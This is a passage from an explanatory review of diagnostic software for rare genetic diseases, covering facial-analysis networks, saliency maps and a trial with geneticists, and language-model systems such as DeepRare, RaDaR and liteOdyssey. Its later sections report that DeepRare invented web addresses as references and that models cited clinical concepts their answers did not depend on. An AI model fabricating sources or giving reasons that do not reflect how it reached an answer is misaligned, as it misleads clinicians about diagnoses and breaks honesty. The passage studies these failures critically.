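With so few alerts, the program probably misses many children. At 1 to 3%, 3,000 to 9,000 of the 300,000 charts would belong to children with a rare genetic disorder. Doctors have already diagnosed many of them, but 5 to 10 alerts a month are unlikely to cover the rest. ThinkRare cannot yet read doctors' free-text notes, and the team plans to add language models for this. Alexandre White-Brown, the genetic counsellor who manages the project, told Spichak that data quality can be worse for children who are not White or who live in rural areas, so the program may miss these children more often.

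An alert from ThinkRare does not name a disease, so the physician decides only whether to refer the child. One boy it flagged, Antony, was diagnosed at age ten with Chung-Jansen syndrome, an extremely rare genetic condition. Testing then found the same syndrome in his brothers and mother, whom the program had not been searching for.

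## Facial analysis tools and image explanations

Facial analysis tools start from a photograph, whereas Exomiser and LIRICAL need someone to describe the patient's features in words first. An experienced geneticist may recognise a syndrome from the overall look of a face, which geneticists call its gestalt, before working out which features suggested it. Face2Gene, which the company FDNA offers free to healthcare professionals, does something similar. Its scores are harder to check than LIRICAL's because they come from pixels rather than a list of findings.

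### From a photograph to a list of syndromes

DeepGestalt, the best-known algorithm in Face2Gene, is a set of neural networks. In *DeepGestalt*, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) describe how it works. It finds the face, places 130 landmarks on it and uses them to straighten it. It then cuts out several pieces, such as the eyes, nose, upper half and whole face, and converts each to a small greyscale image. A separate network scores each piece against every syndrome. DeepGestalt then averages the scores for each syndrome and ranks the syndromes by that average.

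There are too few photographs of patients with rare diseases to train such networks from scratch, so the developers first trained them to tell 10,575 people apart in about 494,000 ordinary photographs. They then retrained the networks on 26,190 patient images covering 216 syndromes.

In a test on 502 photographs that Face2Gene users had uploaded, the software ranked the correct syndrome first in 60% of cases and in the top ten in 91%. It ranked the correct syndrome in the top five in 84% of cases when it combined all the pieces of the image, compared with 77% for the full face alone and 60% for the eyes alone. Five of the researchers worked for FDNA. The test included only patients with one of the 216 syndromes, so the correct answer was always available to the software, whereas a clinic also sees children with other diseases or no disease.

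DeepGestalt's fixed list leaves out syndromes with too few photographs for training. GestaltMatcher, a later tool built on the same technology, avoids this limit by comparing patients' faces with each other. A network turns each face into a long list of numbers, and the software looks for earlier patients whose numbers are similar. A disease can then appear in the results even if the database contains only one patient with it, without retraining the network.

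*Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes a version that was trained on patients with 274 disorders and represents each photograph as twelve lists of 512 numbers. The distance between two faces is small when their lists have the same pattern of high and low values. The individual numbers have no medical meaning, so a physician cannot find one that measures, for example, the width of the nose.

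In *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024) compared the tools on 4,796 photographs, including 323 of healthy people. DeepGestalt was more accurate for the syndromes it covered, but GestaltMatcher covered over three times as many.

| | DeepGestalt | GestaltMatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Different syndromes suggested | 340 | 1,128 |
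| Recall@1 | 56% | 43% |
| Recall@10 | 79% | 67% |
| Recall@30 | 88% | 76% |

The GestaltMatcher figures may be out of date. Reiter and colleagues tested version 0.8.0, while *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* used version 1.2.0. Researchers have also replaced the original network with newer designs that recognise disorders more accurately, according to *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025).

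### What the physician can inspect

*The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features* explains to paediatricians that Face2Gene shows a ranked list of 30 syndromes, each with some information about the syndrome and a bar showing similarity from low to high. The physician can compare the child with the description of each syndrome, but the bar doesn't show which part of the face raised the score.

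GestaltMatcher gives a more concrete explanation because its results come from particular earlier patients. The GestaltMatcher Database holds photographs, HPO terms and genetic diagnoses, so a physician with access to it can compare two faces side by side. This explanation is faithful but partial. The distance between the faces produced the ranking, but the physician still has to work out why they are close. Two children can resemble each other because they have the same syndrome, are related or have the same ancestry.

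Neither tool's score is a probability. In Reiter and colleagues' test, the median score for GestaltMatcher's top suggestion was 0.42 for healthy people and between 0.39 and 0.43 for the patient groups. DeepGestalt's median was 0.23 for healthy people and about 0.4 for patients, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. Neither tool can return "no syndrome", so both list possible syndromes even for a healthy child.

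That list will probably include Angelman syndrome, which causes severe developmental delay but often only mild facial signs. DeepGestalt put it in the top 30 for 83% of healthy people, and GestaltMatcher for 84%. Even if DeepGestalt listed it for every patient who has it, a top-30 listing would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 compared with healthy people. A physician should therefore give almost no weight to seeing Angelman syndrome in twentieth place.

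Face2Gene has a third algorithm, D-Score, which estimates whether a face is unusual at all. Given one random patient and one random healthy person, D-Score would give the patient the higher score about 86% of the time. DeepGestalt's top score would do so 73% of the time, and GestaltMatcher's 55%, which is little better than chance.

### How to make a saliency map

Researchers have tried to make facial analysis networks easier to check by adding saliency maps. In the simplest method, occlusion, a program covers a small square of the photograph, records how far the predicted probability of the syndrome falls, then moves the square and repeats. The map shows the squares that cause the largest falls in red.

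DeepLIFT, another method, compares the photograph with a neutral reference, such as a blurred copy. Suppose the network's raw score for Kabuki syndrome is 4 for the girl's photograph and 1 for the blurred copy. DeepLIFT works backwards through the network's layers and divides the difference of 3 among the pixels. The eyes might get 2 in total, the mouth 1.2 and the nose −0.2, meaning the nose counted slightly against Kabuki syndrome. A different reference image can give a different map.

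A saliency map of a face is often a scatter of coloured dots, so Sümer, Waikel and colleagues (2023), in *Region-based Saliency Explanations on the Recognition of Facial Genetic Syndromes*, proposed a summary of it. They rescale the map so that its lowest pixel is 0 and its highest is 1. Other software outlines the eyes, nose and mouth. The region relevance score is then the average value of the pixels inside each outline:

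region relevance = sum of the rescaled values in the region ÷ number of pixels in the region

Rescaling and averaging can both mislead. Rescaling gives every map a pixel with a value of 1, so a bright red spot appears even if the network was almost undecided. Averaging can hide a small feature. If 100 of the nose's 2,000 pixels have a value of 1 and the rest 0.1, the nose scores 0.145. A mouth with a uniform value of 0.3 would score about twice as much, even though the most relevant spot in the face was on the nose.

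The larger problem is that both the map and the score identify an area of the face but not which feature in that area mattered. If the girl's eyes are red on the map, the network may have responded to her long eye openings, the colour of her irises or her squinting.

Textbooks often describe people with Williams or Angelman syndrome as cheerful and smiling. In *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI*, Patel, Othman and colleagues (2024) found that their network gave patients with these syndromes a significantly lower probability of the correct diagnosis if they weren't smiling. Expression made no such difference for Noonan syndrome or 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 22. When an image explanation highlights the mouth in red, the network could therefore be responding to the wide mouth of Williams syndrome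 or just to a smile.

A physician who suspects that a smile affected the score can take another photograph. Her agreement with the network is a weak check for this effect, because the same group earlier found that clinicians also recognised Williams syndrome more often in smiling patients.

The maps themselves may also be unreliable. In 2023, Sümer and colleagues had three clinicians mark which of 50 HPO terms they could see in each of 171 photographs, and tested whether regions with more of these features got higher relevance scores. With the mapping method DeepLIFT, the correlation was 0.51 for the mouth, 0.16 for the eyes and 0.05 for the nose, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Another method, DeconvNet, gave −0.41 for the mouth. The networks and photographs were the same, so the disagreement came from the mapping methods. A physician who sees only one map cannot know what another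 method would have shown.

The mapping methods did particularly badly on Kabuki syndrome. Clinicians had marked eye features in most patients with Kabuki syndrome, but only 2 of the 15 methods gave the eye region significantly different relevance in these patients than in unaffected people. The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs may lack the detail to show some eye features.

### Where geneticists look

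One natural way to check a saliency map is to compare the areas it highlights with where a geneticist would look. Duong, Johny and colleagues used an eye tracker to make this comparison in their 2024 paper, *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*. They showed 16 faces, ten with different genetic conditions and six unaffected, to 22 genetics clinicians and 22 non-clinicians for seven seconds each. The clinicians correctly judged whether the person had a genetic condition 85.6% of the time, and the non-clinicians 76.9%.

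The researchers couldn't get the code or data behind Face2Gene, so they trained their own network and made occlusion maps for each patient's true diagnosis. They compared these maps with the gaze of the clinicians who had correctly recognised that the person had a condition. Their measure of overlap divides the area that both maps mark by the area that either marks, so identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0.

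The average overlap between the saliency maps and the clinicians' gaze maps was 0.15. Because the team had trimmed each saliency map to about the same area as the gaze map, this means that only about a quarter of each map's area also appeared on the other. When they kept only the areas of strongest gaze, the overlap fell to 0.10. The gaze maps of accurate clinicians and accurate non-clinicians overlapped much more, at 0.47.

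Despite this mismatch, the network separated the affected from the unaffected faces without error and labelled 13 of the 16 correctly. Many syndromes affect several parts of the face, so a network could correctly recognise one from the mouth and a geneticist from the eyes. Gaze is also an imperfect record of what matters to a clinician. Duong and colleagues point out that an expert may see the decisive feature at once and spend the remaining six seconds looking for subtler ones.

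Some of the mismatch may come from the method. People look at the eyes, nose and mouth of any face, so the researchers subtracted each group's average gaze pattern to map where clinicians looked more than usual. A network that relies on the eyes in every photograph could overlap poorly with these maps even if the clinicians relied on the eyes too.

A map is more useful as a warning when it highlights something that cannot be a sign of the disease. Duong and colleagues mention chest X-ray networks that detected COVID-19 partly from clues outside the lungs. If the red area in the girl's photograph is a feeding tube or the wall behind her, the geneticist has good reason to take another photograph before considering the suggestion further.

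### A trial with 31 geneticists

The 2025 study by Sümer and colleagues tested whether these explanations help geneticists make the right diagnosis. The team invited 124 medical geneticists and analysed answers from 31, most of whom had more than ten years' experience. It randomly assigned 18 to see only the network's predictions and 13 to see DeepLIFT maps and region relevance scores as well.

Each participant judged 18 faces, three with each of five syndromes (22q11.2 deletion, Angelman, Kabuki, Noonan and Williams) and three unaffected. For each face, they first chose one of the six answers without help and rated their confidence. They then saw the network's probabilities, with or without the explanations, and answered again. By design, the network was wrong about one face in three.

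They scored each change of answer as +1 if it corrected a mistake and −1 if it introduced one, so an average of 0.056 means a net gain of 5.6 correct answers per 100 faces.

| Average change after seeing the AI output | Prediction only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faces | +0.056 | +0.031 |
| Correct answers, AI right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Correct answers, AI wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
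| Confidence, AI right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

The explanations did not improve accuracy. The group without them gained slightly more overall, but the difference was not significant and was much smaller than the variation between participants. When the network was wrong, both groups lost about 21 correct answers per 100 faces, although an explanation should be most useful in these cases because it could show the geneticist that the network had used poor evidence.

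The changes in confidence were more encouraging. On a scale from −2 to +2, the group with explanations gained more confidence when the network was right and lost more when it was wrong. In a clinic, a geneticist who feels less sure might order another test or ask a colleague. But the differences are small and uncertain, and participants still chose the wrong answer despite their doubt.

The AI output also helped geneticists only on faces with obvious features. On those nine faces, both groups gave about 14 more correct answers per 100. On the nine faces with subtle features, where geneticists most needed help, the prediction-only group gave 2 fewer correct answers per 100 and the group with explanations gave 8 fewer.

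The geneticists found the predictions more useful than the explanations. On another scale from −2 to +2, they rated the usefulness of the predictions at 0.66 in the prediction-only group and 0.54 in the other group. Saliency maps got −0.44 and region scores −0.55, and over a third of the ratings for each were the lowest possible. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation almost identically and used their names interchangeably in comments, so they evidently did not find the region scores simpler than the saliency maps.

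In the free-text comments, 9 of 13 people in the prediction-only group called the tool helpful, 3 called it unhelpful and 1 was neutral. In the group with explanations, 3 of 11 called the tools helpful, 7 called them unhelpful and 1 was neutral. Two people in that group said they didn't know how to use the explanations, despite a tutorial at the start. How useful participants found the explanations correlated weakly (about 0.15) with how much their answers improved. This might mean that the maps help a few people, or help with a few photographs. It could also mean that people rate a map as useful when it happens to accompany a correct prediction.

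With 31 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. It tested one network, five fairly well-known syndromes and two related kinds of explanation. Participants saw only a photograph, without the child's history, growth or genetic results, and had to choose an answer even when they would normally have asked for more information. The trial's findings still agree with earlier studies of saliency maps in other tasks, which Sümer and colleagues cite.

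The overall gain also depends on the trial's artificial error rate. If the network had been wrong about 1 face in 10 and the geneticists had responded the same way, predictions alone would have added about 15 correct answers per 100 faces, and predictions with explanations about 11. The trial is therefore better evidence of how geneticists perform when the network is right or wrong than of how much the network would help in practice.

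### A Kabuki face that the network got wrong

One photograph in the trial showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the network predicted 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. Both groups answered less accurately after seeing this prediction. Accuracy fell more in the group with explanations, although its members were less confident in the wrong answer.

The 89.5% is weaker evidence than it looks because the network had to divide 100% among the few diagnoses it could give. Considering prevalence would have made a physician more confident in the wrong diagnosis, because 22q11.2 deletion syndrome affects about 1 in 4,000 babies and is roughly eight times as common as Kabuki syndrome.

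The saliency map strongly highlighted the eyebrows, which in people with Kabuki syndrome are often arched and sparse at the outer end. A geneticist who re-examined the eyebrows because of the map might have recovered the correct diagnosis. The map showed only that the eyebrows influenced the network's output, so it was not evidence for 22q11.2 deletion. The expert who reviewed the case for the researchers suspected that many clinicians don't know about this sign, and that the highlighting may have distracted them or led them to doubt Kabuki syndrome.

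The expert also thought that the child's nose resembled that of patients with 22q11.2 deletion, a syndrome that is hard to recognise from the face without a lot of experience. Only 3 of the 22 clinicians in the eye-tracking study named 22q11.2 deletion from a photograph of a patient who had it, while 11 named Kabuki syndrome from a photograph of a patient with that syndrome. Few geneticists are well placed to contradict a network about a face they find so difficult to recognise. A genetic test for the deletion would settle the matter far better than a closer look at the map.

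The map seems to have helped with a photograph of Noonan syndrome that the network got right. It drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome, and the group with explanations improved more than the other group. In both cases, a geneticist could use the map only if she already knew which feature to look for in the red area.

### Explanations that name features

An explanation such as "highly arched eyebrows, long eye openings" would be easier to check, because the geneticist can look at the child and disagree. Sümer and colleagues suggest concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a set of named features and then calculate the diagnosis from them. If such a model lists arched eyebrows and the girl's are straight, the geneticist can correct the entry and see whether Kabuki syndrome still ranks first. The researchers did not test this in their trial.

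Several groups are building the parts for such a tool. *Association in Facial Phenotype, Gene, Disease* (Song, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,147 records from 509 publications, each linking a group of patients to named facial features and genetic variants. Models trained on these records use features instead of pixels, so their explanations can refer to those features. *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination* (2026) describes FaceMesh2HPO, which predicts HPO terms from a photograph, whereas most earlier networks predict the disorder directly. *FaceKit* (2026) converts a face into measurements between landmarks, so researchers can compare patients using reproducible numbers.

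Named features have to be labelled for training, which is slow. In 2023, Sümer and colleagues had over 3,500 photographs but labelled HPO terms in only 171. Clinicians also differ in which abnormalities they notice and what they call them, as Reiter and colleagues point out, so a model would learn from inconsistent labels. If part of what makes a face recognisable has no HPO term, a model that uses only named features will miss it.

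Another approach is to show the physician images of how the face would have to change to alter the prediction. Sümer and colleagues cite a pneumonia study in which users found such images more useful than saliency maps. Patel and colleagues have built software that removes or adds a smile while keeping the rest of a patient's face nearly the same. They used it to study how a patient's expression affects geneticists, but similar software could let a physician test whether a network responds to a smile or to the shape of the mouth. The software would have to change only one feature at a time, which is hard to guarantee with generated faces.

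### Age and ancestry

Facial analysis networks are trained mostly on children's faces. Reiter and colleagues found that D-Score gave older healthy people higher scores than younger ones, probably because it treated signs of ageing as signs of a syndrome. They advise caution with patients over 21. D-Score also tended to give healthy men and boys higher scores than healthy women and girls.

The same study reports that ethnicity did not appear to influence D-Score, but this is weak reassurance. The researchers could only compare White people with everyone else, and they had no ethnicity data for about half of the photographs. They also compared the groups' scores, which can be similar even if the correct syndrome comes first much less often in one group.

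*Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*, a study of patients in Colombia, concludes that ancestry can change how a disease affects the face, and that these differences influence the accuracy of current diagnostic tools. A feature that is unusual in one population may be common in another, so a network trained mainly on European faces could miss a syndrome in a child of African ancestry or mistake a normal trait for a sign of disease.

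More varied photographs should help. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) presents its collection as a global reference for how facial features vary in rare diseases. A hospital cannot easily solve the problem alone. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* reports that institutions that adapt GestaltMatcher using only their own patients often get a less accurate model than the shared one.

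Until developers report accuracy separately for different populations, a physician should treat a low score as weak evidence against a syndrome when the patient differs from the people in the training data. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, recommends similar caution and notes that some disorders of brain development have no consistent facial pattern in any population. A physician who suspects one of these disorders should not cancel a genetic test because the patient's photograph looks unremarkable.

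## Language models that give written reasons and references

A saliency map would colour the two-year-old girl's eyebrows red, whereas a language model can write that arched eyebrows suggest Kabuki syndrome and cite a paper that describes them. The geneticist can usefully check the girl's eyebrows and read the paper, but neither check shows that the eyebrows or the paper contributed to the model's answer.

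### How DeepRare produces an answer

DeepRare is an agentic system, which means that a language model runs other software, reads the results and chooses the next step. The central model is DeepSeek-V3 by default, and it can use more than 40 tools. Zhao and colleagues describe the process in detail. If the geneticist pastes in the girl's notes, it goes roughly like this:

1. DeepRare converts the notes into HPO terms, such as "Hypotonia" and "Short stature".
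2. It uses the terms to search the web for papers and guidelines, and to search a database for earlier patients with similar features. It also runs older programs that rank diseases from HPO terms.
3. The central model reads all this and writes a tentative list of diseases.
4. If the girl has had exome sequencing, other software (including Exomiser) ranks her variants, and the central model revises the list.
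5. DeepRare then checks its own list. It matches each disease to an entry in Orphanet or OMIM, two standard catalogues, and searches for documents about that disease. The central model reads them and decides which diagnoses still fit. If none does, DeepRare goes back and searches further.
6. The central model writes a final ranked list, with reasons for each disease and links to the sources.

The self-check is not fully independent, because the same model generates the list of diseases and evaluates it. The new documents can help rule out a disease, but they are less likely to reveal one that the model missed, since DeepRare searches only for diseases already on the list.

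DeepRare takes about 5 to 10 minutes per case, according to Chen and colleagues, who ran it to compare it with their own model, RaDaR.

### How accurate DeepRare is

Using HPO terms alone, DeepRare had an average Recall@1 of 57.18%. The next best system, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, had 33.39%. Both figures are averages over sets of cases that differ a lot in difficulty. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 78% of 40 cases from research papers, which tend to describe typical patients, and in 29% of 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital.

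Most of DeepRare's advantage comes from the material it retrieves. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.99% on its own across five public sets of cases, and 56.94% as part of DeepRare. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V3, the figures were almost the same (26.11% and 54.67%). The database of earlier patients seems to matter a good deal. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepRare's results on 370 published cases as 39.5% without that database and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. When DeepRare cites an earlier patient, the geneticist should therefore read that case and check how closely it resembles her own patient's.

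Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It listed the correct disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. However, the physicians could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, which may have lowered their top-five score.

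The physicians received only the HPO terms that DeepRare received. They could search the internet, but they couldn't see the child, read the notes, ask the parents when the symptoms began or order a test. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how well people and software interpret a list of terms, but it doesn't show that DeepRare would outperform the same physicians in a clinic, where much of their skill lies in deciding what belongs on the list. The team also dropped those of the original 200 cases that the physicians thought had too little information, so the remaining cases were probably easier than average.

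### What the 95.4% figure measures

Zhao and colleagues report in the abstract of their *Nature* paper that experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning chains, "confirming their validity and traceability". The experiment behind this figure assessed only the references. Ten specialists reviewed 180 randomly chosen cases, three to each case, and marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of references were accurate by this standard.

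A reference can pass this test even when the diagnosis is wrong. If DeepRare wrongly concludes that the girl has Noonan syndrome and cites a good review of Noonan syndrome, the reference passes because the review is reliable and relevant to that conclusion. Wrong diagnoses probably often came with references that passed. If the 180 cases were like the rest, DeepRare's first suggestion was wrong in about 75 of them, yet fewer than 5% of the references failed.

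The specialists also had no way to judge whether a reference had influenced the diagnosis. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the list of references, none of which shows whether or how the central model used a paper. DeepRare finds some of its papers during the self-check, when it looks up diseases already on its list. A paper found this way may have helped to keep Kabuki syndrome on the list, but it can't be why the disease was first added.

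Zhao and colleagues found two main kinds of bad reference in DeepRare's output: web addresses it invented when it had no real link, and real sources that had nothing to do with the patient's true disease because the diagnosis was wrong. A physician will catch an invented address as soon as she clicks on it, but an irrelevant paper is much harder to catch because it exists and may describe the suggested disease accurately.

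### What goes wrong when DeepRare fails

Checking the references would not have exposed most of DeepRare's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues had three specialists determine what went wrong in 200 cases where the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five diagnoses.

| Main problem | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 82 (41%) |
| Named a disease that looks like the correct one | 77 (38.5%) |
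| Named a different disease with a related cause | 31 (15.5%) |
| Stated a false medical fact | 5 (2.5%) |
| Misused a source it had found | 5 (2.5%) |

A geneticist who checked every fact and link would have found the main problem in only about 10 of these 200 cases. In most of the others, DeepRare had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions and in some healthy people. It also gave too little weight to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which few diseases cause.

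When a model gives a finding too much or too little weight, the error is hard to see in prose but easy to see in LIRICAL's bars. A sentence such as "the antibodies and the low enzyme level support this diagnosis" gives no weights, so the physician has to estimate the likelihood ratios herself.

Even the right weights may not distinguish diseases that look alike. For instance, DeepRare often confused a disorder of the gene *CTCF* with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Zhao and colleagues think that HPO terms alone can't separate such pairs, which a genetic test can often tell apart.

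### What HPO terms leave out

Suppose the girl's notes record that she was very floppy at birth, fed poorly for three months and has slowly grown stronger since. DeepRare's first step might turn this into "Hypotonia" and "Feeding difficulties". That would omit the timing and her improvement, even though improvement makes many serious diseases less likely.

Partly for this reason, DeepRare gives its central model the original notes along with the terms. But its searches for papers and similar patients use only the terms, so a detail without a term cannot affect the results.

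RaDaR works directly from the notes, without the conversion. It is a fairly small language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' notes elsewhere. Chen and colleagues trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. They used synthetic cases because most rare diseases have too few real ones.

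To make a synthetic case, the researchers picked features of a disease according to how often each one occurs. They then made some vaguer, replaced a few with features of similar diseases and often left some out, as happens in real notes. They had GPT-4o write a case history from the result without giving it the name of the disease, so that the histories would not all read like textbook descriptions. They gave it the name only afterwards, to correct mistakes.

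RaDaR's results fell sharply at all three hospitals when it had only HPO terms. The strongest evidence comes from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which contributed 211 patients, compared with 35 and 27 from the other two.

Chen and colleagues also ran DeepRare on patients from the same three hospitals. Its top five included the correct disease in about 32%, 37% and 63% of cases. RaDaR scored similarly with HPO terms alone (35%, 29% and 56%) and much higher with the full notes. The gap between the two systems therefore seems to come largely from their input rather than their reasoning. But DeepRare was at a disadvantage, because one of its tools was unavailable and Chen and colleagues had only part of its database of earlier patients.

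Other groups are trying to preserve more of the information in patients' notes. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RareDxR1* that any fixed vocabulary loses information. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to diagnose directly from notes. It ranked the correct disease first in 55.5% of 1,025 published cases, compared with 44.2% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Shyr (2026) describes RARE-PHENIX, which keeps HPO terms but is designed to choose them better. It extracts features from the notes, converts them to HPO terms and ranks the terms by how much they help with diagnosis.

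### Tests on patients whom other doctors could not diagnose

RARE-PHENIX was trained on data from 2,671 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US programme for people who remain undiagnosed after a normal medical work-up. These patients are a much harder test than published cases. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) tested two language models on 90 UDN patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed. For half of these patients, at least 7.6 years passed between their first symptom and the end of their evaluation.

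The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each received a summary of the patient's history and had to list possible diagnoses with detailed reasons and suggested next steps. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

GPT-4o's list included the exact diagnosis for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%) and Llama's for 9 (10.0%). The network's physicians had diagnosed 5 (5.6%) by clinical review. When the scorers also counted answers with the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype, GPT-4o's share rose to 23.3% and Llama's to 16.7%. A list from GPT-4o took five seconds and cost about three cents.

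GPT-4o's advantage over the physicians was statistically significant, but the true advantage could be small because the significance test treated the physicians' 5.6% as exact, though it is based on five patients. The scorers also graded only the diagnoses, so the study provides no evidence on whether the model's reasons were sound, although a physician would have had to read them to decide which suggestion to pursue.

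Both models are now old, and newer ones do better on such patients. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested GPT-5.3 on 515 patients from the network. They had physicians score a sample of its answers on the same scale, and estimated that its lists included the exact diagnosis for 26.6% of patients. That is twice GPT-4o's share, but the patients were different, so the comparison is rough. With a written set of instructions called liteOdyssey, GPT-5.3's share rose to 31.8%.

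### liteOdyssey, a policy that physicians can edit

Nguyen and colleagues built liteOdyssey around what they call a policy, a plain-English document that sets out how an expert would work through a case. A general-purpose language model follows the policy, using a few tools to search gene and disease databases. A physician can change how liteOdyssey reasons by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

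The policy has eight phases. The model first forms an impression from the patient's most specific features. It then uses a tool to find genes that match the HPO terms, checks how well each gene's link to disease is established, and sets out the evidence for and against each candidate. It must then check whether the leading diagnosis leaves anything unexplained. If so, it searches for recently described diseases. Before writing the final list, it compares the leading diagnosis once more with its closest rivals, including rarer ones.

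Many of the rules are specific enough for a geneticist to dispute. If one gene's matching score is more than twice that of a gene from another disease family, the model must follow the score and ignore its general impression. If the patient lacks a typical feature, the model may note this but must not rule out the disease. A geneticist might well object to the second rule, since a single absent feature can be decisive in LIRICAL. She can find the rule, reword it and rerun old cases to see what changes.

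The first version of the system came from experts' own practice. GPT-5.4 applied it to 50 published cases, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each attempt, looked for the rule behind any failure and proposed a revision. A clinical expert accepted a revision only if it was medically sound and did not worsen the results on the 50 cases. The team repeated this 42 times and changed the system in 17 of those rounds.

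GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases with liteOdyssey and in 26.5% without it. The gain was about the same for the 679 diseases that had not appeared in the 50 development cases (59.0% compared with 25.9%), so the policy is evidently more than a list of hints about particular diseases. Nguyen and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, gives an average of 35.4% for language models used on their own.

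The team also added liteOdyssey's parts one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows Recall@1 for two sets of cases. The second set covers diseases that they could not link to an Orphanet entry, many of them probably new or poorly catalogued.

| What GPT-5.4 had | 370 published cases | 150 cases of hard-to-link diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical features only | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt as well | 36.8% | 4.7% |
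| Access to medical databases as well | 44.9% | 30.7% |
| The full policy and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% |

A better prompt made little difference, but the databases helped a lot. The policy added another 11 percentage points in the first set and 30 in the second. The written rules don't account for all of this gain, because the last row also includes tools that the team built for liteOdyssey.

The gains were smaller for the 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. After the team adapted the policy using 50 of these patients, Recall@1 rose from 16.7% to 20.4%. If the 2025 and 2026 figures for the network's patients are at all comparable, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 helped more than the policy did.

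### Reading a policy and reading one answer's reasons

A physician can read liteOdyssey's policy to learn how the model is supposed to handle every patient's case. A hospital can review the policy before anyone uses the system, much as it would review a clinical guideline, and a correction applies to all later patients. The reasons given with an answer concern only one patient, so a geneticist who finds a mistake in them can disregard that answer, but the next patient's answer may contain the same mistake.

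However, she can't learn from the policy what happened in this girl's case, because the policy is a set of instructions, which language models don't always follow. The results above show that the policy improves the model's answers on average, but not that the model applied any particular rule to any particular patient.

The log is more useful for that than either the policy or the written reasons. liteOdyssey records each search the model made and the results. One published case was a patient with Myhre syndrome, whose features included a thickened skull and stiff joints. GPT-5.4 alone ranked a different bone disease first. With liteOdyssey, it made 29 tool calls, and the log shows that the gene *SMAD4* ranked first in the phenotype search and that a separate disease search returned Myhre syndrome. A physician can repeat these searches. The log reliably shows what the model retrieved, but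 the model still wrote the account of how it weighed the results.

A log can also help locate a mistake. In a case of Nijmegen breakage syndrome, GPT-5.4 alone gave the right answer, and liteOdyssey replaced it with a very similar immune disease. The log shows which literature search brought up the wrong disease and the later comparison in which the model chose it. liteOdyssey labelled this answer moderate confidence. Nguyen and colleagues counted 85 answers that were right without liteOdyssey and wrong with it, and 70 of them were labelled low or moderate confidence. The other 15 were labelled high confidence, so a physician relying on the label would have had no warning that they were wrong.

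### How researchers test whether written reasons are faithful

One way to test faithfulness is to change the input and see whether the model's reasons reflect the change. For example, a researcher can give the model the referral letter with and without the words "query Kabuki". If the model answers "Kabuki syndrome" only when the letter includes those words, they evidently determined the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention them.

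Researchers can also start from a model's stated reasons and test whether its answer depends on them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six language models and asked each for an answer and the main clinical concepts behind it. They then removed one of these concepts from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as necessary. Only 23.3% of the concepts were necessary by this test.

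One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, which results from the 22q11.2 deletion, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding. Its reasons included the baby's unusual features and the heart defect. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the jaw and palate details from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. They concluded that the model had cited the jaw and palate without using them.

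That conclusion is too strong, because a finding can matter without being necessary. Suppose a disease has starting odds of 1 to 10,000 and a patient has four findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 30. Together they raise the odds to 81 to 1. Without any one of them, the odds are still 2.7 to 1, so the answer stays the same whichever finding the researcher removes. LIRICAL would score zero on this test, even though it multiplies all four ratios and shows the physician that it did.

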